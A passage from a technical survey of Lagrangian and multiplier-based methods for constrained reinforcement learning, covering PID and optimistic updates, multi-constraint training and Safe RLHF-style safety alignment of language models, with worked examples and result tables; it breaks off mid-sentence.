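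The KL penalty helps by pulling the policy towards one particular mixture of actions. But Li and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian is still linear in the multipliers, so the standard proofs of last-iterate convergence don't apply.

One alternative is dual descent, which trains the policy almost to completion before each change to the multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) starts from this approach. Dual descent avoids changing the policy and the multiplier at the same time, but repeating the training for every multiplier value takes a lot of compute for a large model. Researchers have therefore put more work into better multiplier updates.

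### Two repairs to the policy update

Many algorithms use a critic, a network that estimates the future score from each state. If one critic learns the reward minus λ times the cost, its estimates become outdated whenever λ changes. Stooke and colleagues trained one critic for the reward and another for the cost, then combined the two estimates using the current λ.

They also divided the policy's objective by 1 + λ, since a large multiplier λ would otherwise cause a large and possibly destabilising change in the policy. With λ = 1.2, the reward has a weight of 0.45 and the cost 0.55.

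Both repairs are cheap, and neither stops the multiplier from overshooting.

### Responding to the present and the trend

For that, Stooke and colleagues used PID control, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of past excesses, kept from falling below zero, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The developer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual method.

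With K_I = 10 and K_P = 10, the four measured rates in the first example would give multipliers of 1.4, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.0. The multiplier now peaks in round 2 and starts to fall while the rate is still above the limit. (A real policy would respond to the stronger penalty, so the rates would also change.)

The proportional term acts like friction. With very small steps, the plain updates in the two-action game give x″ = −x, the equation of a pendulum that swings forever. Adding a proportional term changes this to x″ = −x − K_P·x′, and the swings die out. The integral term is still needed because the proportional term is zero at the limit, where the multiplier must be 1.

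Stooke and colleagues tested the method in OpenAI's Safety Gym with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. On one task they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Without a proportional term, small values produced large swings in cost, while large values removed the swings but lowered the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and left the agent little chance to learn the task. With a proportional term, the swings mostly disappeared for K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. The proportional term also reduced total violations during training on all four tasks tested, as long as K_I was below 0.1.

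The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the rise in cost before it reached the limit, which the plain update cannot do.

### An older method in disguise

The proportional term turns out to be closely related to the augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969. That method adds a penalty on the square of the violation. To minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, it works with

f(x) + λ·g(x) + (c/2)·g(x)².

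The gradient of this formula is ∇f + (λ + c·g)·∇g, so the optimiser moves as if the multiplier were λ + c·g. A controller with only proportional and integral terms (PI control) produces the same sum, with K_P in place of c. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that for an equality constraint, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of parameters, given suitable starting values. For a limit such as "at most 5%", the sequences can differ, but both methods converge to the same solutions if they start close enough.

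This explains why plain multiplier updates failed to settle at x = π/6 in the earlier problem of minimising cos x with sin x at most 0.5. At the right multiplier, 0.577, the curve cos x + 0.577·sin x has a local maximum at π/6, so a minimising optimiser moves away from it. Adding the squared penalty with c above about 1.54 turns that point into a local minimum. PI control with the same gain has an equivalent effect.

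The link also gives some guidance on tuning. Raising K_P damps the swings and makes more solutions reachable, but setting it too high makes the problem badly conditioned (steep in some directions and nearly flat in others), which slows training. The right value depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance, so Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest using the existing schedules for raising c in the augmented Lagrangian method.

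The equivalence holds when the policy takes one gradient step between multiplier updates. PPO usually takes many steps on each batch of data while the multiplier stays fixed. For such cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian. Their theory therefore helps explain PI control but does not prove that it works in the PPO experiments that made it popular.

### Optimistic updates

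An optimistic update corrects each step with a guess about the next one. If g_t is the latest excess, it replaces g_t with

2·g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}).

Under proportional-integral (PI) control with equal gains, the multiplier moves in proportion to the current excess plus the change in the excess since the last update. If the excess falls from 7 points to 4, the multiplier moves as if the excess were 1, because the 3-point fall is subtracted from 4.

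Li and colleagues apply the idea to language models. In their theoretical algorithm, both the policy and the multipliers make a trial move, and the real moves then use the results. They prove that the final policy approaches the best feasible one, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per round, under three assumptions:

- some policy meets every threshold with room to spare;
- all reward scores lie within fixed bounds;
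- the reference policy gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.

The proof of that rate covers policies that can take any form. For a neural network, the guarantee is only of convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution. The neighbourhood's size depends on estimation errors and on the minimum probability in the third assumption. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that probability can't exceed about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the bound may be nearly uninformative for a real model.

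They illustrate the method on the two-action problem, with a reference policy that takes the risk 30% of the time, a KL strength of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6. Plain updates oscillated, while optimistic updates converged. However, a linear approximation near the solution shows that plain simultaneous updates spiral outwards only if the step size exceeds 0.05/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.24. Below that, the KL penalty is strong enough to make them converge. The example is therefore good evidence that optimistic updates work with larger steps, but weaker evidence that plain updates can't work.

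The same applies to their test on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They chose large step sizes to make the plain method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the plain version ended up less safe. The test used the ordinary PPO update for the policy and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier, so the tested algorithm differs from the one in the proof. Learned reward and cost models, not people, scored the results.

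### Disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different control engineering technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), to make two changes to the multiplier update.

One method is to lower the target gradually. If a policy has a 12% violation rate and the final target is 5%, the controller moves the target smoothly from 12% to 5%. If the violation rate is steady at the start and the path's speed is 0.1 per update, the target is about 10.2% after 10 updates, 6.4% after 30 and 5.3% after 50. This avoids a sudden large penalty but tolerates more violations early in training.

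The other change is an observer, a running calculation that estimates everything else pushing the cost up or down, such as noise and changes in the policy, so that the multiplier can cancel it. With a constant target, the paper's update formula reduces to PID control with particular gains, so the observer is in effect a way of choosing those gains. The program adjusts the observer during training.

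The table gives the share of training during which the cost exceeded its limit, for two tasks with simulated cars. TRPO, DDPG and TD3 are other training algorithms.

| Algorithm | Push a box: plain / PID / ADRC | Reach goals: plain / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% / 62% / 42% | 81% / 72% / 47% |
| TRPO | 55% / 45% / 29% | 64% / 49% / 34% |
| DDPG | 66% / 52% / 47% | 71% / 72% / 68% |
| TD3 | 81% / 70% / 41% | 75% / 73% / 71% |

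ADRC had the lowest violation rate in all eight comparisons, though its lead was small for DDPG and TD3 on the second task. Even the best result, 29%, would be unacceptable if each violation damaged a real car.

In a separate PPO comparison on the goal task, the full method had a violation rate of 33%, against 79% for PID. Without the moving target, the method is a PID controller with different gains, and its rate was 65%. Better gains therefore seem to account for the drop from 79% to 65%, and the moving target for most of the further drop to 33%. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid trial-and-error tuning, but the violation rate still depended heavily on one of the remaining gains. It was 70%, 33% and 20% with that gain set to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, respectively.

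### Computing the multiplier afresh

The obvious way to avoid a step size, which is to solve for the best multiplier after each batch, is simpler but fails. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the policy is within the limit and as large as the developer allows if the policy exceeds it. With a 5% limit, a change from 4.9% to 5.1% would switch the penalty from zero to the maximum.

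Making the multiplier proportional to the excess removes the jump: λ = β·max(0, c − d), where c is the average cost, d is the limit and β is a constant. But the penalty is then zero unless the average cost exceeds the limit. The two-action problem needs λ = 1, which with β = 10 requires an excess of 0.1, so the risk would settle at 40% instead of 30%.

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) set the multiplier to λ = β·(c + m − d), clipped between zero and a maximum. Here c is the average cost, d is the limit, and m is a second average of the cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. Suppose the limit is 25 and the average cost is 10, but the highest-scoring episodes have an average cost of 20. The multiplier is positive because 10 + 20 exceeds 25, so the penalty applies before the policy starts producing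 more episodes like those. Because m depends on λ, the program finds λ with a short numerical search.

On HASARD, a set of simulated tasks that the agent sees through a first-person camera, this method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while meeting the cost limit.

The method has no step size for the multiplier, but β still needs tuning. When the cost is exactly at its limit, the formula gives λ = β·m, which is the correct multiplier for only one value of β, and calculating that value requires already knowing the correct multiplier. The convergence proof, which covers small problems without neural networks, requires β to be low enough, but the guaranteed bound on violations gets tighter as β rises.

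### How much tuning remains

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of these methods in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and compared the results with those of two automatic methods, plain updates and PI control. They repeated each setting 10 times and tested the automatic methods at two cost limits per task, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

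The best fixed multiplier varied with the task and the limit, and there was no obvious rule for predicting it. Automatic updates did well without needing this value in advance. In an earlier comparison on four navigation tasks, plain automatic updates matched the best fixed multiplier on two and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues think this is because training proceeds very differently when the multiplier can change.

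The four running tasks, which limit a robot's speed, show how closely each method kept to a cost limit of 25. The figures are average costs over the last 5% of training.

| Robot | Best fixed multiplier | Plain updates | PI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| Walker | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
| Ant | 0.5 | 27.8 | 18.6 |

The fixed multipliers, which the team read off smoothed curves, left most of the allowance unused. Plain updates ended above the limit on one task, and PI control did so on two. PI control made training smoother, but it did not reliably reduce violations or increase reward. These results are averages, and individual runs varied widely. The half-cheetah's cost under PI control had a standard deviation of 28, so some runs must have been well over the limit.

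This is limited evidence against Stooke and colleagues' findings, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one PI setting, with both gains at 0.0001. At that gain, a cost 10 above the limit raises the integral term by 0.001 per update. Each run had 1,750 rounds of data collection, so if the multiplier was updated once per round, it could correct a large error only slowly. This suggests that PI control needs tuning too, and that a setting from one project may not suit another.

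Other evidence also suggests that the step size is the weak spot. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that changing it noticeably changed the learning curves, especially for a method that predicts a separate multiplier for each state. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of the software that Spoor and colleagues used, warns that a large step size or starting multiplier can lead to low reward and a small one to violations. Both kinds of failure can occur in one set of results. When Ji and colleagues had several agents jointly control one robot, a plain multiplier method finished with an average cost of 0 on three of eight speed-limit tasks and 59.7 on another.

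For a new project, PI control with a modest proportional gain is a reasonable default. It takes a few lines of code, and the developer can start with the plain update and add the proportional term if the cost swings. The developer should also save versions regularly and release one that meets the limit on fresh data, since the last version may come from a point where the cost has swung above the limit. Spoor and colleagues also raise the option of training with a stricter limit than the real one, which leaves a margin for runs that end with too high a cost.

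### Reading the multiplier

At an exact solution, a multiplier can be positive only if its cost equals the limit. Plotting the multiplier alongside the measured cost therefore helps an engineer diagnose problems.

| Multiplier | Measured cost | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling towards the limit | Normal early training | Continue, and watch for overshoot |
| Rising | Stuck above the limit | The limits are incompatible, or the policy is learning slowly | Train on the costs alone to see whether any policy meets the limits |
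| Swinging in a regular cycle | Swinging a quarter of a cycle ahead | Delay in the integral term | Add or raise the proportional gain |
| Jumping without a pattern | Noisy from batch to batch | Small batches or gains that are too high | Average the cost over more data, or lower the gains |
| High | Far below the limit | The multiplier is still high from earlier violations | Let it fall, and cap it or add a proportional term in the next run |
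| Zero | Below the limit | The limit isn't restricting the policy | Check that the threshold is strict enough and that the classifier isn't missing violations |
| Zero | Above the limit for several updates | Probably a bug, such as a reversed sign | Check the update on one batch by hand |
| Steady and positive | At the limit | Training has probably settled | Test the saved policy on fresh data |

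## Meeting several thresholds at once

An agent with five limits has five multipliers that all act on the same policy. Reducing one constrained quantity can increase another, so a multiplier that has settled may start moving again when a different one changes. Each new limit either shrinks the set of feasible policies or leaves it unchanged.

A policy that meets every threshold may still be useless. A delivery robot that never leaves its dock hits nobody, breaks no speed limit and stays out of every forbidden area. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) points out that doing nothing satisfies any number of spending limits at once, but may not satisfy more general constraints, which can conflict with each other. A minimum speed would rule out staying in the dock, but it would also make it harder to find a policy that meets every threshold.

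### Searching for three penalty weights

Roy and colleagues ran the clearest controlled test of this problem, using their video-game characters. A character earned 1 point for reaching a green tile and a little extra for getting closer to it. The researchers first tried fixed penalties, with seven weights for each unwanted behaviour, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination.

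| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a marker | 7 | Many |
| Look at the marker, avoid lava | 49 | 2 |
| Look at the marker, avoid lava, keep energy up | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker barely interferes with walking to the tile, so all seven weights met that requirement. But lava is often in the agent's way. The two pairs of weights that worked were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. Most of the other 47 pairs produced an agent that broke a limit or did the task badly.

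The largest search took just over a billion steps of simulated play. A finer grid might have contained a solution, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search method would help. But with seven weights per behaviour, five behaviours would need 16,807 runs. Adaptive multipliers should scale much better, at least in theory. For problems small enough to list every state, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves that the data needed grows at most in proportion to the number of constraints, if the developer tolerates a small violation.

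### Five limits and a failed task

Roy and colleagues trained agents with adaptive multipliers and indicator costs. They limited looking away from the marker to at most 10% of steps and being off the ground to at most 40%. They limited standing in lava, exceeding a speed limit and running low on energy to at most 1% of steps each.

With any one of these limits, the agent learned to meet it and reach the tile within 3 million steps. When all five applied together, it met them all but failed the task completely, even after 10 million steps, because almost any change to its behaviour would have broken a limit.

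The way the team kept the multipliers under control contributed to the failure. They used multiplier normalisation, which turns the multipliers into shares of a fixed total:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Training adjusts a number z_k for each limit, and a₀ plays the same role for the main reward. The main reward gets the share left over from the limits, λ₀ = 1 − Σλ_k. Because the shares add up to 1, a limit that stays unmet for a long time can't keep making the policy updates larger. This prevented the collapse in the earlier test with an impossible limit.

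But because the total is fixed, the limits can also take too much weight from the task. Suppose a₀ is 0, the lava limit has z = 5 and the other four limits have z = 0. Lava then gets 96.7% of the weight and the main reward gets 0.65%, so the agent learns almost nothing about reaching the tile.

The fix was to make task success a sixth constraint. The agent had to reach the tile in at least 99% of episodes, and failing at the task raised that constraint's own multiplier. The agent then eventually met the other five limits and did the task.

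It learned much faster after one more change. Success is a sparse signal, since a character that has never reached the tile gets no hint about how to do so, whereas the main reward also pays for getting closer. The team therefore let the success constraint lend its weight to the main reward, which they call a bootstrap constraint:

weight on the main reward = max(λ₀, λ_success).

If the success constraint in the example also has z = 5, lava and success each get about 49% of the weight. The main reward's own share is only 0.3%, but it uses the success constraint's 49% instead. Once the agent succeeds often enough, λ_success falls and the main reward returns to its own share.

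The agent escapes its useless behaviour by temporarily breaking limits, which is acceptable in a game but might not be for a robot learning in a real warehouse. A strict success threshold makes the agent learn the task first, while a loose one only gets it moving before the other limits take priority.

Other researchers had already put a minimum on task performance. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) minimises a cost while keeping the reward at or above a minimum. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by setting the reward to zero and describing a robot's whole task through constraints, so the multipliers supply all the weights.

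### How far the game results carry over

Roy and colleagues repeated the experiment in a much larger world with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that threw the character into the air. They dropped the speed limit, leaving four limits, and lowered the success threshold from 99% to 80%. They also tightened the lava limit to 0.1% of steps. Training took up to 50 million steps, and the agent again met its limits and completed the task.

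These are simulated navigation tasks, and the results for the smaller world average only five training runs. The comparison with fixed penalties is also uneven, because each agent in the weight search trained for 3 million steps, while the five-limit agents trained for 10 million. I doubt this explains the 343 failures, but a longer search might have found weights that worked.

Two features of the set-up would be hard to reproduce for a chat assistant. First, the programmers could write exact tests for standing in lava or reaching a tile, while harm and helpfulness need learned or human judgements. Second, the character in the smaller world received its violation rates for the current episode as an input, so it could tell when it was close to a limit. An assistant that answers one prompt from each user has no running count of violations to use this way.

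### Conflicting and redundant limits

The difficulty depends on how the limits interact as well as how many there are. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare two costs using the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which are the directions in which a change to the network would raise each cost fastest. Two limits conflict if the cosine is strongly negative, are redundant if it is close to 1, and are independent if it is near 0. This relationship can change as the policy changes. For a car drifting out of its lane towards another vehicle, lane-keeping and collision avoidance may be redundant, while a minimum speed conflicts with both.

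Suppose the best directions for lowering two costs are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is −0.8. Their sum is (0.2, 0.6). A small step along it lowers both costs, but each falls only a fifth as fast as it would if training followed its own direction alone. A modest reward gradient could cancel this progress.

In one of their tests, a simulated car earned reward for driving in a circle, with limits on crossing a boundary and on going too fast. With these two limits, the plain multiplier method earned an average reward of about 140 across four training algorithms. Adding a third limit, on going too slowly, reduced this to 22. The table shows the results with all three limits. A worst cost of 1 means the car exactly met the limit it came closest to breaking.

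| Method | Average reward | Average worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply all three penalties | 22 | 2.9 |
| Penalise only the worst violation | 5 | 2.7 |
| Penalise one limit at random | 213 | 1.5 |
| Gradient shaping | 197 | 0.7 |

Yao and colleagues propose gradient shaping. At each update, the method goes through the limits in random order and skips any that conflict with or duplicate one it has already kept. It then trains on one of the kept limits, chosen at random. The randomness helps the agent escape a policy where opposing penalties hold it in place.

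Even when the method keeps all three limits, its penalties push on average only a third as hard as the plain method's, so some of the gain may come from giving the reward more influence. The average also hides failures, as the worst cost with one of the four algorithms was 1.18, above the limit.

Similar conflicts occur in language models. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) trained models to answer maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. It tested nine methods of combining the scores for these three goals, including a Lagrangian method. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, eight methods made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak. The ninth failed to learn. On a newer model of similar size, most methods improved all three scores.

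They explain the decline with covariance, which is positive when two scores tend to rise together. For a small update, a behaviour improves if its score has a positive covariance with the combined score. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.20 and a covariance of −0.15 with brevity. If the two have equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the combined score is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, so accuracy improves. Doubling the weight on brevity makes it 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so accuracy declines. Lu and Jiang built a controller that raises a behaviour's weight when this covariance falls too low. Final accuracy was 43.5% with the controller and 35.8% with fixed weights. Since the same three goals conflicted in one model and not in another, a developer can't assume that a combination of thresholds that worked on one model will work on the next.

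### Three or more standards in recent systems

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach from the video-game study to a driving model with 3 billion parameters. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table gives results on real test scenes. Progress is how far the car gets along its route, relative to a rule-based planner.

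| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.84 |
| Hand-tuned weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.89 |
| Gated reward, zero after any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.94 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.72 |
| Their constrained method | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.80 |

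The method reduced progress by about 5% and greatly reduced driving off the road, but it missed all three targets. The failure rates imply that the car broke at least one rule in 7% to 13% of scenes. On harder, synthetic scenes, the three compliance rates fell to 85%, 83% and 90%.

Girgis and colleagues also found that multipliers can interfere with one another purely because of how the scores are calculated. Their training algorithm compares several attempts at the same scene and rescales the scores by how much they vary. If it combines the reward and costs before rescaling, the influence of each cost depends on its variation as well as its multiplier. When they trained the car this way, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the car still missed the target for that behaviour. Rescaling each score separately raised the share of scenes in which the car stayed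 on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%.

They also trained language models on school maths problems, with brevity as the reward and constraints on correctness, format and giving a whole-number answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, using an average of 257 tokens. A comparison method without adaptive multipliers used only 127 tokens but answered 76.8% correctly. Making the main task a constraint worked here as it had in the game, although the answers were longer, because brevity matters less than correctness.

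Many limits aren't necessarily hard to meet together if the same behaviour helps with most of them. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trains a two-legged robot with limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of its joints, and on its posture and gait. With six joints, the first three types alone make 18 limits, but gentler movement helps with most of them. Limits on harm and refusal may be harder to meet together, even though there are only two.

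### The multiplier as a price

A multiplier also tells the developer how much reward a standard costs. Suppose training has found the best feasible policy π* and the correct multipliers. Extending the earlier inequality to several limits, every policy π satisfies

J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π*) + Σ λ_k·(J_Ck(π) − d_k).

If the developer loosens limit k by δ, a newly permitted policy can exceed the old limit by at most δ and can't exceed any of the others. Its reward is therefore at most λ_k·δ higher than the previous best. By the same reasoning, tightening the limit by δ lowers the best achievable reward by at least λ_k·δ.

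Suppose an assistant is allowed at most 5 harmful responses per thousand, and the multiplier on this limit is 0.2 points of helpfulness for each harmful response per thousand. Raising the limit to 7 would gain at most 0.4 points, and lowering it to 3 would lose at least 0.4. If the multiplier for false claims is zero, loosening the limit on them gains nothing.

An experiment in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows which limits are worth loosening. A simulated car had separate limits for entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. Loosening only the hazard limit raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, and loosening only the vase-motion limit raised the vase-motion cost from 1.67 to 5.16. Loosening only the limit on touching vases changed almost nothing, because the car rarely touched them. With all three limits loosened, the car achieved a return of 14.15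 at a total cost of 12.45. A version with one limit on the combined cost had a lower return, 12.5, and a higher total cost, 17.2.

Prices need some care in practice:

- **Normalised multipliers** are shares, so the price is λ_k/λ₀. In the lava example this is about 148, which suggests an unmet limit more than an expensive one.
- **Redundant limits** share a price. If two limits are identical, only the sum of their multipliers has a definite value, and either one alone may look free.
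- **Swinging multipliers** are not prices at any single moment, so the developer should wait for them to settle.

A high multiplier may also come from a faulty measurement. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes a vision-language model with limits on harm and on refusing harmless requests. The automatic measure overstated refusals by 0.16, and the refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model was refusing only 2% of harmless requests. Harmful responses fell only from 8.9% under ordinary training to 7.6%. After two repairs to the training, they fell to 4.8%, with at most 2% over-refusal. A developer who trusted the multiplier might have loosened the refusal limit, even though the measure was at fault.

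### When the thresholds cannot all be met

If the limits are incompatible, more training won't help. The developer can relax one of them or stop, and should decide which before seeing the results.

Relaxing standards in a stated order keeps the most important ones intact. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a planner, which chooses a sequence of actions by sampling many candidates, keeping the best and sampling again near them. The planner filters the candidates by one requirement at a time, starting with the most important. If no remaining candidate meets a requirement, the planner keeps those that violate it least and ignores all less important requirements for that round.

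The planner was tested on a simulated robot whose lane to the goal ran through a forbidden area, so the robot had to leave the lane or enter the area to get there. Progress toward the goal was ranked first, and the rules to stay in the lane and avoid the area were ranked below it, in either order. Under both orders, the planner reached the goal in all 20 runs and broke only the lowest-ranked rule. With equal weights on the rules, the robot also reached the goal every time, but it broke the more important of the two lower rules in 20 runs under one order and 11 under the other. Carefully tuned weights did as well as the planner. A method that put feasibility before the task broke neither the lane rule nor the area rule, but never reached the goal.

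The priority order therefore has to include the task. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ranked progress below avoiding a forbidden area and staying in the lane, their planner could satisfy both rules by standing still. That would be right if both rules were non-negotiable. If only the forbidden area is dangerous, progress should rank below avoiding it but above staying in the lane.

Limits can also be relaxed during training. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro) searches for the policy and the limits together, with a penalty for each relaxation. Suppose the penalty for allowing u extra harmful responses per thousand is 0.05·u² points of helpfulness. Relaxing the limit slightly more then adds 0.1·u to the penalty per unit, so it is worthwhile until this equals the multiplier, which is the helpfulness gained per unit. If the multiplier stayed at 0.2, training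 would allow 2 extra harmful responses per thousand. This method suits a threshold that the developer guessed, but it suits a legal limit poorly, because it would allow a violation if the gain in helpfulness were large enough.

For a limit of that kind, the developer should stop and withhold the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) includes a safety test after training, which is a natural point to decide this. An agent already in use can also stop and hand the task to a person when every available action would break a rule.

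## Training language models under constraints

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on simulated agents, which can practise using little compute. Training a language model takes more compute, because after each change to a multiplier the developer has to generate new responses, score them and update a network with billions of parameters. The developer therefore has to choose between adjusting the multipliers during training, as Safe RLHF does, and working them out first so that the model needs only one training run.

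### How Safe RLHF works

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that could follow instructions, and went through the same three steps three times:

1. Collect prompts. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that drew out harmful answers.
2. Generate three to six responses to each prompt, have annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and train new reward and cost models on those judgements.
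3. Train the assistant with PPO and an adaptive multiplier.

Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 62% of the time when they gave a single overall verdict.

The multiplier update differs slightly from the standard one because it works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − threshold).

This keeps λ positive without clipping, but a small multiplier recovers slowly. If the step size α is 0.04, as in the last two rounds, and the average cost is 2 points too high, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.083 in one update. A multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1008 and needs more than 100 updates to get back to 1. After a long run of safe responses, the penalty may therefore respond late to a new problem.

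Annotators judged responses to prompts written for the 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the attack prompts from each round. The share they judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The test was deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer harmful answers from both models.

Dai and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the models in pairs, and turned the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Human judges rated the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would therefore win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Based on GPT-4's judgments, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

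### Was the adaptive multiplier responsible?

The fall to 2.45% reflects all the changes made over three rounds, including new attack prompts and newly trained reward and cost models. To test the multiplier itself, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

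This is good evidence that using an adaptive multiplier saves searching for a good fixed weight, but weaker evidence that fixed weights can't do as well. With a KL penalty, some fixed weight should in theory give the same policy as the constraint. Either none of the seven weights was close enough to that value, or changing the weight during training helped in a way the theory doesn't cover.

### The best policy for a given multiplier

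The KL penalty also makes it possible to write down the best policy for any given multipliers. Let r(y) be the reward for response y to some prompt, g_k(y) its score on behaviour k, and m_k the required minimum for the average of g_k. For given multipliers, the combined score of a response is

s(y) = r(y) + Σ λ_k·(g_k(y) − m_k),

and training maximises the average of s(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Now define a policy that raises the probability of high-scoring responses:

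π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(s(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(s(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β·ln(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this into the training objective turns it into

β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the best policy for these multipliers, and its value is β·ln Z.

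Averaging that value over prompts gives the dual function:

D(λ) = β·E[ln Z].

When a strictly feasible policy exists, the duality gap is zero, so the lowest value of D over non-negative multipliers is the best score any feasible policy can reach. D is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest. Its slope with respect to λ_k is the average of g_k under π_λ, minus m_k. If the slope is negative, the policy falls short of the minimum m_k and λ_k should rise.

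Suppose an assistant has three possible responses to a risky prompt. The figures are invented.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Helpfulness r | Safe g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful answer | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Full answer | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

At least 90% of responses must be safe, and β is 1. The dual function is then

D(λ) = ln(0.2·e^λ + 0.3·e^(1+λ) + 0.5·e²) − 0.9·λ.

| λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Full answer | D(λ) | Slope |
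|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 17.3% | 78.4% | 1.55 | −0.68 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 53.8% | 33.0% | 0.62 | −0.23 |
| 3.49 | 17.7% | 72.3% | 10.0% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 | 19.2% | 78.4% | 2.4% | 0.54 | +0.08 |

The lowest point is at λ = 3.49, where exactly 10% of responses are unsafe. The careful answer gets most of the probability because it is as safe as the refusal and more helpful. Finding this multiplier took only arithmetic on three scores, with no training.

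### Finding the multiplier first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, built a training method on this result. They estimated D from a sample, because nobody can list every response that a real assistant might give. They generated 128 responses from the reference policy for each of 1,000 prompts, scored them for helpfulness and safety, and searched for the multiplier that minimised the estimate. A developer who changes the minimum or the KL strength can reuse the same scores.

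Their minimum requires the new model's average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a margin of at least b. The arbitrary constants in learned scores cancel out of this difference, but like any limit on an average score, the margin doesn't determine what share of responses are harmful.

With the multiplier fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary training problem with the score r + λ·g. Huang and colleagues solved it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that also comes from the formula for π_λ. The formula implies that the difference between the scores of two responses is

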